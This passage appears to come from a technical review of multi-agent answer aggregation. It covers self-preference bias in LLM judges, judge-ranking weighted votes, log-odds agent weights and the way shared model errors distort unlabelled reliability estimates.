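Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove style altogether. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, repeated this 30 times, and then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale. The models wrote no story text, so there was no phrasing to recognise, but a simple classifier could still identify which model made a selection about half the time (chance would be 10%). When selections weren't labelled as the judge's own or another model's, seven of the ten judges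 gave their own higher average scores. The preference was 0.003 points after the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

The labels had a much larger effect. Chae and colleagues told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, and the true author made no detectable difference. Six judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. In a repeat of the experiment with research proposals, judges also gave higher overall scores to work labelled as their own, by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but slightly lower scores for feasibility.

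Familiarity can't explain why a label changes the score of an identical item, so belief about authorship must be a separate cause. The result without labels is weaker evidence against familiarity. Chae and colleagues argue that a judge should find its own typical selections familiar, but their main analysis doesn't measure perplexity, and a list of sentences someone else wrote may not be much easier for the judge to predict just because it would have picked the same ones.

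In the medical study, revealing the models' names slightly reduced the average bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions, which seems to contradict the label effect. Different labels may explain the discrepancy. "Your own selection" directly identifies the judge as the author, whereas a product name does so only if the model can recognise the name as its own. A product name also introduces the product's reputation.

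Familiarity therefore probably explains part of a judge's preference for answers like its own in open-ended writing, but less of its failure to catch its own bugs. Awuni and colleagues point out that a direct test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

### From rating quality to choosing a correct answer

Most of this research doesn't test a panel judge's actual task, which is to choose the correct answer from several. In the four-family study and the medical study, judges picked the better answer without an answer key, and doctors haven't finished reviewing the medical answers. The study of labels used story ideas and research proposals. Pombal and colleagues did test correctness, but in their main coding experiment the judge assessed outputs one at a time instead of choosing among rival answers.

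*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) comes closer, because it studied judges on tasks such as mathematics, where each answer is right or wrong. As Chae and colleagues summarise it, stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference was deserved because those answers were objectively better. Pombal and colleagues add that judges tended to favour their own output even when it was objectively worse, which is the error that would discard a correct minority answer. But comparing a judge's own output with a competitor's leaves out much of what happens in a split panel, where several agents may repeat the same wrong answer and the judge may see how many gave it.

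The bias could be smaller in a panel than in these studies. A judge's taste matters less when a question has one correct answer, and a judge that can verify the answer has little need to rely on style. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, taking the judge's first choice from a fixed set of candidates beat a majority vote by 5.2 points overall, so judges can be useful selectors even if they are biased.

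The bias could also be larger, at least on questions that most of the panel got wrong. Such questions are likely to be hard for the judge too, and Chae and colleagues cite 2026 research that attributes about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing hard questions.

Whether a preference helps or hurts then depends on which side the judge's relatives are on. In the invented panel of 1,000 questions, the choice between majority and minority matters on 260, and the majority is right on 190 of them. Suppose a neutral judge picks the right side 80% of the time, and family preference shifts its choices by 10 percentage points towards the side its relatives wrote:

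| The judge's relatives wrote | Right minority answers recovered, of 70 | Right majority answers overturned, of 190 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 56 | 38 | 1.8 points |
| The majority answer | 49 | 19 | 3.0 points |
| The minority answer | 63 | 57 | 0.6 points |

A judge that favours the majority's model family recovers seven fewer correct minority answers than a neutral judge. Its net gain is still higher, because it overturns the majority less often and the majority is usually right. A team that tracks only net gain would choose the biased judge without noticing the loss of correct minority answers.

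If all the agents are copies of one model, family preference can't favour one candidate over another. Familiarity could still favour a tempting mistake if its text were more predictable than the correct answer's. The early self-consistency results suggest this effect would be small, since PaLM assigned nearly the same probability to its right and wrong solutions.

### Choosing and correcting a judge

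The most direct remedy is a judge from a family that has no agent on the panel. In the four-family study, this would remove the 3.4 to 8.4 points of extra support in the table. Switching to a different model from the same family is not enough, because GPT-5 wrongly passed a related model's failed code about 12 times as often as code from unrelated families. Models from different companies can also make similar errors. Kohli found that the two models with the most similar errors came from Anthropic and Google. An independent judge also helps little if it is much weaker. The Gemma judge disagreed with a balanced panel of judges on 58.3% of comparisons, largely because it so often chose answers by their position.

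Hiding authorship takes almost no effort. The system should remove phrases such as "your previous answer", given the 0.43-point effect of such labels, and it may as well remove model names. But every judge in the medical study favoured its own answers without seeing any names, so hiding authorship isn't enough on its own. The system can also rewrite all the candidates in one style, which more than halved the two Llama models' preference for their own answers. In a panel, however, the rewriting model may "correct" an unusual but sound argument, so the system should at least check that each final answer is unchanged.

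Several judges from different families usually do better than one. When Pombal and colleagues combined five judges by majority vote, the ratio of wrongly passed failures fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's code and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's, with no clear change for Qwen3-235B's. On the simple instructions, none of the reductions was large enough to rule out chance. Like agents, judges share errors, and these five tended to pass the same failed outputs. Variety still seems to help. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which assesses whether agents act safely, the two most accurate three-judge panels each drew on three companies, while panels with two judges from one company did worse.

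Changing the judge's instructions can also reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices, which makes it harder for one attractive feature to decide the result. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, with no apparent loss of ability to recognise clearly better answers. Much of that average came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, where it fell by 69.9%; the average fall in the other three was less than 20%. The method is also poorly suited to questions with one correct answer, because a clear, well-organised wrong answer could lose on accuracy and still win on the other four qualities.

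Asking the judge to reason more does not reliably reduce the bias. In the same experiment, having it explain its reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly. Pombal and colleagues found no clear trend for GPT-5 on the simple instructions. Its ratio was 1.7 at low reasoning effort, 1.5 at medium and 1.6 at high, and the margins of error were much wider than these differences.

Letting judges debate can make them more biased. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested judges for bias towards answers in a certain position, longer answers, answers that display their reasoning, and answers that most others supposedly prefer. All four biases rose sharply after the first round of debate, and further rounds did not reverse the increase. A *meta-judge*, a model that reads several judges' verdicts and makes the final decision, was more resistant. Adding an agent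 designed to be free of bias helped the debates more than the meta-judges. It is reasonable to suspect that debate also increases self-preference, but the study did not test this. Hu and colleagues found that debate can make capable judges more accurate overall. Both results may hold, since a judge can improve on average while becoming more biased on particular kinds of answer. Collecting the judges' verdicts independently avoids this risk of added bias.

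A team can test its judge on split votes where the correct answer is known. The team should compare how often its judge and an outside judge each pick answers from the first judge's model family, counting right and wrong answers separately. If the team's judge picks more of the right answers but no more of the wrong ones, it is probably just better at interpreting its family's answers. If it also picks more of the wrong ones, the team should use a different judge.

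## Using a judge's ranking together with the vote

A system can combine a judge with a vote by asking the judge to rank all the candidates, then giving extra weight to votes for those near the top. The fullest test of this idea is *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji et al., 2026), which separates three questions: whether the agents produce a right answer, whether a judge recognises it, and whether the selection rule then returns it.

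### A medical panel that kept the popular error

The study began with 2,450 multiple-choice questions from MedXpertQA. Every agent ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and each of four protocols was run on the whole set three times. In the simplest protocol, one agent answered. In the second, five agents answered separately and voted. In the "open committee", five agents answered, read one another's answers, confidence scores and evidence, and answered again. A judge then read both rounds and decided. In the "evidence board", five agents answered once and a program pooled their evidence, leaving out the agents' names, the vote counts and any explicit link between a piece of evidence and an answer. A judge then decided from what remained.

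| Protocol | Accuracy | Tokens used, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 39.88% | 1.00 |
| Majority vote of five | 41.06% | 4.96 |
| Evidence board | 41.89% | 6.07 |
| Open committee | 42.20% | 10.73 |

The committee beat the vote by 1.14 points (95% interval 0.42 to 1.90) but used more than twice as many tokens. The board's lead of 0.83 points could be due to chance. The vote was little better than one agent, which is unsurprising because the agents were five copies of one model with the randomness setting at zero.

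The systems scored 13 to 14 points below oracle accuracy because they often failed to report a right answer that was available. When the most common first answer was wrong and a less common one was right, the committee still reported the most common answer 73.25% of the time. The board did so less often, 59.61% of the time, perhaps because its judge couldn't see how many agents supported each answer. But the board was no more accurate overall, so losses on other questions probably offset this gain.

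Ji and colleagues tried four patterns of communication among five agents, and in each pattern more than 90% of the discussions ended after one round. Forcing all of them to run for six rounds didn't consistently improve accuracy, and it used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as a single agent.

### How well a judge ranks the candidates

To measure a judge's reliability separately from any selection rule, the study used *rank AUC*, the chance that a right candidate ranks above a wrong one from the same pool:

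rank AUC = right-wrong pairs in which the right candidate ranks higher / all right-wrong pairs.

A rank AUC of 1 means that every right candidate ranks above every wrong one, and a random order would give 0.5 on average. In the circle puzzle, two candidates give the right answer, 4, and three answer 3, so there are six pairs of a right and a wrong candidate. If the judge ranks the right candidates first and fourth, the first outranks three wrong candidates and the fourth outranks one, so rank AUC is 4/6, or 0.67.

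Ji and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt each question 16 times, or up to 128 times when correct or incorrect attempts were scarce. The share of correct attempts among all those collected for a question is p. In a separate call, the same model then ranked pools of eight attempts, given their reasoning in shuffled order but not the answers they had selected.

Across 15,336 questions and about 824,000 right-wrong pairs, rank AUC rose steeply with p. It was below 0.5 where right candidates were rarest, so there the judge tended to rank wrong reasoning above right reasoning. The study summarised the rise with an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

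rank AUC = 0.5 + A / (1 + (o(m)/o(p))^β),

where o(x) = x/(1 − x) is the odds, A is the total rise above chance, β sets the steepness and m is the value of p at which the curve is halfway up. The midpoint m was 14.7%. The formula can't go below 0.5, so it misses the below-chance results at the bottom end.

Ji and colleagues tested whether the judge ranks better at higher p only because the pool holds more right candidates. They gave it pools that always held two right candidates and six wrong ones, and rank AUC still rose with p, with a midpoint of 12.2%. The share p therefore seems to reflect the question itself. When a model rarely gets a question right, its right and wrong reasoning are also harder to tell apart.

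The midpoint was 13.8% on MMLU-Pro, 29.8% on GPQA and 28.6% on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. It was 36.9% on that exam's open-answer questions, where another model decided which answers matched the reference.

The generator's reasoning setting also affected how the judge's reliability varied with p. The DeepSeek judge ranked candidates generated by a second model, Mimo v2.5, with Mimo's optional reasoning switched either off or on. Mean rank AUC was 0.849 in both cases. But with reasoning off, the judge's reliability hardly changed with p, while with reasoning on it rose sharply around a midpoint of 19%. A team that tested its judge on only one setting could therefore badly misjudge how well it would handle hard questions on the other. *Variation in Verification* (2025) also found, in separate experiments, that the generator matters. A judge's ability to recognise correct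 solutions depended mainly on the difficulty of the problem, while its ability to spot wrong ones depended mainly on the strength of the model that wrote them.

A further test examined what the judge relies on, using 713 pools in which correct candidates were outnumbered. Rank AUC was 0.684 when the judge saw both answers and reasoning, 0.655 with reasoning alone and 0.654 with answers alone. When the researchers paired answers with reasoning from other candidates, it fell to 0.482. The judge's ranking evidently depends in part on whether an argument fits its conclusion. But the judge did nearly as well with answers alone, which suggests that it also works out its own answer and favors candidates that agree with it.

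### Turning a ranking into votes

To combine the ranking with the vote, Ji and colleagues gave each candidate the weight

wᵢ = (k − i)ᵗ,

where k is the number of candidates, i is the candidate's rank counting from 0, and t sets how much the ranking matters. The rule adds up the weights behind each answer and reports the answer with the highest total. At t = 0 every weight is 1, which is a majority vote.

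Suppose only one of five agents answers 4 in the circle puzzle, the other four answer 3, and the judge ranks the right candidate first:

| t | Weights, from first rank to last | Total for 4 | Total for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 25, 16, 9, 4, 1 | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | 125, 64, 27, 8, 1 | 125 | 100 |

The right answer does not win until t = 3. From then on, the top-ranked candidate outweighs all the others together, so the judge's first choice always wins. If the four agreeing agents were right instead, the judge's mistake would defeat their answer at t = 3 but not at t = 2. With eight candidates, the judge's first choice is not certain to win until t = 5, which leaves more room for a compromise.

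A mixture can also select the right answer when both the vote and the judge's first choice are wrong. Suppose three of eight candidates are right, the other five share a wrong answer, and the judge ranks the right ones second, third and fourth. The wrong answer wins the vote five to three and is also the judge's first choice. At t = 2, however, the right answer wins by 49 + 36 + 25 = 110 to 94.

Ji and colleagues applied these rules to 81,390 stored pools of eight candidates, five pools for each of 16,278 questions. Only the rule changed:

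| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One candidate at random | 42.53% |
| Top of a shuffled ranking | 42.47% |
| Majority vote (t = 0) | 63.82% |
| Mixture (t = 2 to 4) | 70.82% to 70.95% |
| Judge's top-ranked candidate (t = 5) | 69.04% |

The mixture gained about 7 points over the vote. The researchers chose t = 2 to 4 after seeing the results, but accuracy barely changed over that range, so the choice can hardly have inflated the gain. The best value of t varied across benchmarks and pairs of models. Pools from Mimo with reasoning off gained most from a strong judge, while those from DeepSeek often did best with a moderate setting.

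### Rare right answers and dominant ones

How the judge's first choice compared with the vote depended on the share of candidate answers that were correct. When less than 12.5% were correct, the judge's first choice scored 6.0 points higher than the vote, and when between 12.5% and 62.5% were correct, it scored 7.9 points higher. Above 62.5%, it scored 3.2 points lower, because the vote was already reliable and the judge sometimes overturned it. About a fifth of the questions were in this last group.

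The judge ranked rare correct candidates worse than chance but still beat the vote on them, partly because the two results cover different ranges of p. The study computed rank AUC in steps of two percentage points, so the lowest group held questions with p below 2%, while the 6-point gain covers all questions with p up to 12.5%. Near the top of that range, the judge ranked correct candidates well above chance.

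But a judge can beat the vote even where its rank AUC is below 0.5. Imagine 100 pools, each with one right candidate and seven that share a wrong answer. The vote gets all 100 wrong. Suppose the judge puts the right candidate first in 20 pools and sixth in the other 80. In sixth place it outranks only two of the seven wrong candidates, so

rank AUC = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2/7 ≈ 0.43.

This is worse than a random order, yet the judge's first choice is right in 20 pools. The selection rule only needs the right candidate to come first, so its rank in the other pools doesn't matter. Even a random order would put the right candidate first in 12.5% of these pools.

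The mixed rules would lose all 20 of these rescues, because a lone candidate can outweigh seven agreeing candidates only when t = 5. They make up for this by protecting correct majorities in other cases. A team that cares especially about lone dissenters could therefore reasonably prefer a higher t than the one with the best overall accuracy.

For the same reason, a high rank AUC doesn't guarantee a good choice. Rank AUC is 0.67 whether the judge ranks the circle puzzle's two right candidates first and fourth or second and third. But with first and fourth the right answer wins at t = 2, by 29 to 26, and with second and third it loses at every t. On the benchmarks, too, a higher rank AUC didn't mean a larger gain. In pools of two right and six wrong candidates, rank AUC was 0.858 on MMLU-Pro and only 0.557 on MuSR, but the judge's first choice gained 4.3 points over the vote on MMLU-Pro and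 10.6 on MuSR. The gain also depends on how badly the vote does.

### Larger pools and the cost of judging

The advantage of the judge's first choice over the vote shrinks as the pool of candidates grows. On about 11,200 questions, the judge's first choice led by 13.5 points with two candidates, where a vote can only confirm an agreement or pick at random. With 14 candidates the lead was 0.75 points, and with 16 the vote was ahead by 0.34. Neither of the last two differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. Ties don't explain the pattern, because odd-sized pools gave nearly the same results.

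With 16 candidates, the judge still picked right answers that the vote missed. In pools where some candidates were right but they made up less than a quarter of the total, the judge's first choice beat the vote by 40.1 points with six candidates and by 20.8 with 16. In pools with a larger share of right candidates, it trailed the vote by 4.0 points with six candidates and by 8.2 with 16. The gains and losses balanced each other in the larger pools. This comparison covers only the judge's first choice, so combining its ranking with the vote in a way that protects strong majorities might keep an advantage in larger pools.

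How the candidates were generated mattered more than how many there were. With 16 candidates from Mimo with reasoning off, the vote scored 20.3% and the DeepSeek judge's first choice scored 57.7%. With reasoning on, the vote scored 61.8% and the judge's first choice 64.8% on the same questions.

Ji and colleagues estimated the price of the judge as

1,000 × (extra cost of judging) / (extra questions answered correctly).

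With up to six candidates, 1,000 additional right answers cost between $0.10 and $0.39. With 14 they cost $6.28, and with 16 there were no additional right answers, so the cost can't be calculated. These costs are estimated from text lengths and DeepSeek's low prices, assuming 90% of the input qualifies for a discount on repeated text. A more expensive judge would raise these costs.

The judge adds little computation here because one call ranks the whole pool. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) studied a design in which a model checks each solution separately and repeats the check many times. In most cases, this design needed at least 32 checks per solution to do well. A small model trained for checking matched the same model with only a prompt while using up to 16 times less computation, so improving the judge can help more than running it more times.

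### Rankings without a separate judge

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) had already used the same weighting formula in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, but they ranked the answers by the model's own confidence, measured by how concentrated its next-word probabilities were. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes those probabilities anyway. With 64 samples from Llama-3.1-8B on competition maths, the vote scored 63.4%, the most confident answer 56.7% and the best mixture 64.1%. The judge's first choice, by contrast, beat the vote, so a judge that reads the reasoning probably provides a much stronger signal than the model's confidence. The best exponent rose from 0.5 with eight samples to 1.2 with 64.

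Even that small gain may not carry over to other models. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, no confidence weighting reliably beat plain voting. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. When a model gave its answer a higher probability, the answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* adds that a confidence signal can separate easy questions from hard ones without separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Rank AUC avoids this problem because it compares only candidate answers to the same question.

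Another approach is to learn the ranking from labelled questions. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small ranker on five features of each answer: its length, its vote share relative to the leading answer, how close its meaning is to that of the other answers, how well the weakest step of its reasoning fits the rest, and how many intermediate steps its supporters share. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the ranker was more accurate with 18 samples from Llama-3.1-8B than a vote was with 99. When both used 99 samples, the ranker's accuracy was 3.6% to 8.0% higher, in relative terms, on three datasets. The ranker needs no judge, but it could rank a correct answer lower because its meaning differs from that of the other answers.

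The agents can also do the ranking themselves. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025), each response ranks several possible answers, and one of the voting rules gives points by position. If first, second and third place earn 3, 2 and 1 points, and one response ranks a, b, c while another ranks b, c, a, the totals are 4 for a, 5 for b and 3 for c. This rule can select a correct answer that many agents put second, but it relies on the agents that chose a wrong answer to rank the correct one highly.

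### Whether the judge selects or solves

A judge that reads the question can also answer it, so some of its apparent skill at choosing between answers may come from solving the question itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the two by running the judge a second time without the candidate answers. On Video-Holmes, a set of questions about videos, a vote among eight answers from a Qwen model was right 58.9% of the time, and at least one of the eight was right 78.8% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.1% alone and 62.0% with the candidates, which beat the vote. A much weaker judge, Phi-3.5, rose from 32.5% alone to 51.8% with the candidates, but was still 7.1 points below the vote. On another set, TempCompass, the judge Muse Spark 1.1 beat the vote by 7.9 points but scored about a point higher without the candidates. Where the vote was already right 91% of the time, neither of the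 two strong judges improved on it.

Ji and colleagues don't report how well their judge answers the questions alone, which matters because their way of producing candidates seems to have created many errors. To get varied reasoning, they prompted the model to consider a particular option each time, moving through the options in turn, though it could choose another if it couldn't defend that one. A random candidate was right only 42.53% of the time over the whole collection. MMLU-Pro supplied 74% of the questions, so accuracy on it could have been at most 57.5%, even if every candidate on the other sets had been wrong. The same model scores between 83.0% and 86.4% on MMLU-Pro when asked normally, according to its developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

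One ordinary answer per question would score roughly 67% to 70% over the whole collection, assuming those rates on MMLU-Pro, the medical experiment's 39.88% on MedXpertQA, and no correct answers on the other questions. The model would surely get some of those right, so a single ordinary call might equal or beat the mixture's 71%, which took eight steered candidates and a judge. The comparison is inexact because the developer used its own prompts and reasoning settings. The steering may also explain why Mimo's vote scored only 20.3% with reasoning off, if the model usually defended whichever option the prompt suggested.

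The comparison between rules is still fair, because every rule had the same candidates. But ordinary candidates would agree on the right answer more often, and the judge's first choice did harm in those cases. More of the remaining errors would also be ones the judge makes, at least when it is the same model as the candidates. The 7-point gain is therefore probably larger than it would be with a normal panel.

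The candidates also came from only two model families, and each pool came from a single model, so the results don't show how a judge would rank answers from a panel of different models, where it might favor some families over others. All tests of the weighting rule used stored candidates and multiple-choice questions, so they don't cover live discussions or open-ended questions.

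## Weighting agents by accuracy and by shared errors

A judge's ranking weights the candidates on one question. A system can also weight the agents themselves by how often they have been right before. This requires no judge or extra model calls, and it lets a lone dissenter win the vote if its record is good enough.

### The log-odds weight

Suppose a question has K options, each equally likely to be right. Agent i gives the right option with probability xᵢ, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the other K − 1 options. The agents' errors are independent.

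If option s is right, an agent that chose s had probability xᵢ of doing so. An agent that chose something else had probability (1 − xᵢ)/(K − 1) of giving its particular answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that s is right, given all the answers, is proportional to the product of these terms. Dividing by the product of (1 − xᵢ)/(K − 1) over all agents, which is the same for every option, leaves only the agents that chose s. Each of them contributes a factor of (K − 1)xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ). Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the likeliest option is the one whose supporters have the largest total weight, where agent i's *log-odds weight* is

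wᵢ = ln((K − 1)xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

An agent that guesses at random has xᵢ = 1/K and a weight of 0. An agent that does worse than guessing has a negative weight, so its vote counts against the option it chose.

Suppose one agent with an accuracy of 0.9 disagrees with three agents that have an accuracy of 0.6 and all give the same answer:

| | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the 0.9 agent | 2.20 | 3.30 |
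| Combined weight of the three 0.6 agents | 1.22 | 4.51 |
| Probability that the 0.9 agent is right | 73% | 22% |

The single agent outweighs the three mediocre agents when the question has two options, but they outweigh it when there are four. With two options, agents that are wrong always agree, so the agreement of three mediocre agents is weak evidence that they are right. With four options, three wrong agents would choose the same option only one time in nine, so their agreement is much stronger evidence. In the formula, going from two options to four multiplies each agent's odds by three, which gives the single agent's answer a factor of 3 and the group's answer a factor of 27.

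This explanation depends on wrong answers being scattered. In the circle puzzle, nearly all the agents that go wrong answer 3. Their agreement means about as much as it would on a two-option question, so the single agent's answer should win even though there are four options. The formula therefore gives the group too much weight on the questions where a correct minority is most at risk of being outvoted.

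Ai and colleagues prove that if the accuracies are known and the errors are independent, no other rule based on the agents' answers is right more often. Equal agents get equal weights, which is why a plain vote is the best rule for them. The weighted vote also beats every single agent, unless one agent's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. The two-option example is such a case:

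| Accuracy of the four-agent panel | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, ties broken at random | 75.6% | 86.2% |
| The 0.9 agent alone | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Log-odds weights | 90.0% | 91.5% |

With two options, the three weaker agents can never outvote the strong one, so the weighted vote always gives the strong agent's answer. With four options, the weaker agents outvote it when all three agree on a different answer, and they are then right about three times as often as they are wrong.

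Ai and colleagues spread each agent's errors evenly over the letters A to D by shuffling the order of the options. But shuffling doesn't separate agents that make the same mistake. If three agents all wrongly answer 3, they will all choose whichever letter is assigned to 3.

### Weights from labelled questions

The formula needs each agent's accuracy, and the obvious way to get it is to check some answers against a key. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, did this for models that choose the better of two responses. If an agent got c of n labelled questions right, its weight is

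ln((c + 1) / (n − c + 1)).

Adding one to each agent's counts of right and wrong answers keeps a short lucky run from dominating the vote. An agent with 20 right answers out of 20 gets a weight of 3.04 instead of infinity, and an agent with 18 out of 20 gets 1.85. The exact weight for 90% accuracy is 2.20, so 20 labels give only a rough estimate.

Li used half of each dataset to estimate the weights and the other half to test them. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of responses and RewardBench has 2,985.

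| Accuracy | JudgeBench, 38 models | RewardBench, 104 models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 70.4% | 90.2% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy itself | 70.7% | 91.0% |
| Log-odds weights, all models | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| Log-odds weights, three most accurate models | 80.3% | 95.7% |

Weighting each agent's vote directly by its accuracy hardly changes the result, because an agent with 90% accuracy counts only 1.5 times as much as one with 60%. With log-odds weights, it counts 5.4 times as much.

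Dropping the weaker models added 6.4 points on JudgeBench. If the errors had been independent and the weights accurate, this couldn't have helped, because the weaker models' votes would already have counted for only as much as they were worth. Many of the 38 models probably share errors, so their small weights add up to far too much. A team can test for this by removing the low-weight agents and checking accuracy on fresh labelled questions. If accuracy rises, the assumption of independence is hurting the results.

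Li nevertheless advises keeping every model, because the paper is mainly about how well the panel's stated probabilities match the truth. After those probabilities were rescaled, the full JudgeBench panel had an average loss of 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the five most accurate models. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right response.) These losses are hard to reconcile with the accuracies. Each wrong choice between two responses adds a loss of at least 0.69, so an average of 0.016 means that the panel was wrong on no more than about 2% of pairs, down from 26% before rescaling. Rescaling a single score could hardly remove that many errors unless nearly all the correct responses had the same label in the data. The advice to keep every model therefore needs checking, and it doesn't apply to a team that only wants the right answer.

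### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels are expensive, while answers from language models are cheap. Ai and colleagues use the agents' answers alone to estimate how accurate each one is. With two options and independent errors, agents i and j agree with probability xᵢxⱼ + (1 − xᵢ)(1 − xⱼ), which one can rewrite as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2xᵢ − 1)(2xⱼ − 1).

Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is (2x₁ − 1)², so agent 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for agent 2 and 70% for agent 3. The calculation uses no answer key, but it assumes that the agents do better than guessing. Ai and colleagues fit all pairs of agents and all options at once, then put the estimated accuracies into the log-odds formula.

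Their second method first builds a provisional answer key and scores each agent against it. The key comes from a rule they call *Inverse Surprising Popularity*. It adapts a rule that Prelec and colleagues published in 2017 for human crowds, which picks the answer that gets more votes than one would predict from the voters' own answers. The original rule did worse than plain voting in a simulation of four unequal agents, with 79.9% against 85.1% on two-option questions. The inverse version changes the prediction and scored 90.5%. It works as follows:

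1. From past questions, estimate how often each agent gives each option when another agent gives a particular option. This needs no labels.
2. On a new question, predict each agent's vote from every other agent's answer, but pretend that the other agent chose an option it didn't choose. Average these predictions.
3. Add up the predictions to get an expected number of votes for each option.
4. Subtract the expected votes from the actual votes, and report the option with the largest difference.

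Ai and colleagues give an example with two options, A and B, and four agents. Agents 1 and 2 are always right, while agents 3 and 4 guess. In the past, agents 1 and 2 have always agreed, and every other pair has agreed half the time. Suppose agents 1 and 2 choose A and agents 3 and 4 choose B, so a plain vote is tied. The rule predicts the probability that each agent votes for A by reversing the other agents' votes. For agent 1, agent 2's vote becomes B, which gives a probability of 0, and the votes of agents 3 and 4 become A, which gives 0.5 each. The average is 1/3, and it is the same for agent 2. For agents 3 and 4, every prediction is 0.5. The expected votes are therefore 1.67 for A and 2.33 for B. Subtracting these from the two votes each option received gives 0.33 for A and −0.33 for B, so A wins.

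The supporting theorem shows only that the right answer's average lead, measured as actual minus expected votes, is at least as large under the inverse rule as under plain voting. A larger average lead doesn't guarantee that the rule picks the right answer more often, and the advantage shrinks as the number of options grows.

The main experiment used GPT-4o, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets. In UltraFeedback, the agents chose the better of two replies. In MMLU, they answered four-option exam questions. The third dataset comes from ARMMAN, a non-profit that gives health information by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, and the agents predicted who would drop out.

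| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Log-odds weights, estimated without labels | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

The two ways of estimating accuracy gave the same results here. The gains of 0.5 to 1.5 points are small but too consistent to be luck, since the weights fitted to pairwise agreement beat the plain vote in 47 of 48 combinations of panel and dataset. On MMLU, however, the best single model beat every method of combining the four models.

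Ai and colleagues also looked at the MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. The plain vote was right on 17.2% of these questions and the weighted vote on 24.8%. Weighting therefore recovered some correct answers that the plain vote lost to a shared error, but the weighted vote was still wrong about three quarters of the time.

### Agreement is not accuracy

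In the four-agent example, Inverse Surprising Popularity favored agents 1 and 2 because they always agreed. Two copies of a single guessing model would produce the same record of pairwise agreement, since they would always agree with each other and agree with the other agents half the time. The rule would favor the copies just as strongly, but it would be right only half the time.

The problem is easiest to see when a system scores agents by how often they agree with the vote. *EMS*, which calls agents one at a time and stops when the result is settled, does this to decide whom to call first. An agent's reliability is

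c / v,

where v is the number of past questions on which the system called the agent and c is the number on which the agent's answer matched the final vote. Consider an expert that is right 90% of the time on two-option questions, in a panel with four agents that are each right 60% of the time:

| | True accuracy | Agreement with the vote, independent errors | Agreement with the vote, four identical copies |
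|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Each other agent | 60% | 70% | 100% |

When the agents' errors are independent, the score understates the expert's lead in accuracy but still ranks the expert first. If the other four agents are copies of one model, they form the majority, and the expert's score falls every time it correctly disagrees with them. The score is circular because it uses the vote to judge which agents are reliable, although it is meant to test whether the vote itself is reliable.

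This does little harm in *EMS*, because the score affects only the order of the calls. Accuracy across six benchmarks was 86.38% with or without early stopping, while early stopping cut the average number of calls from 9.00 to 6.10, compared with 6.52 when agents were called in random order. The harm would be serious if a team reused the score as a vote weight. A low score also probably tends to stay low, because low-ranked agents are called mostly on questions where the first agents disagreed, and agents are less likely to match the final vote on those questions.

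Solving for accuracies from pairwise agreement doesn't avoid the circularity. The expert agrees with each of two copies 58% of the time, and the copies agree with each other 100% of the time. The equations then give the expert an accuracy of 58% and each copy 100%, the same wrong scores as before.

Shared errors can also make real models look more reliable than they are. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested 13 agents from five model families on 160 MMLU questions. Six ran on a small Llama model and were right on 43% to 49% of the questions, while four ran on Qwen models and were right on 76% to 83%. Three standard ways of scoring agents without labels, including simple agreement, all ranked the Llama agents as the most reliable. One of them, the Dawid–Skene method, gave the Llama agents' most common answer on 98.8% of questions and scored 50.0%, compared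 with 62.4% for a plain vote. The same method beat the plain vote on simulated agents with independent errors, so the shared errors caused the failure.

If the agents with the highest estimated accuracy all run on the same base model, the estimate may only be measuring how alike they are. A builder can check for this failure without any labels.

### Counting related agents less

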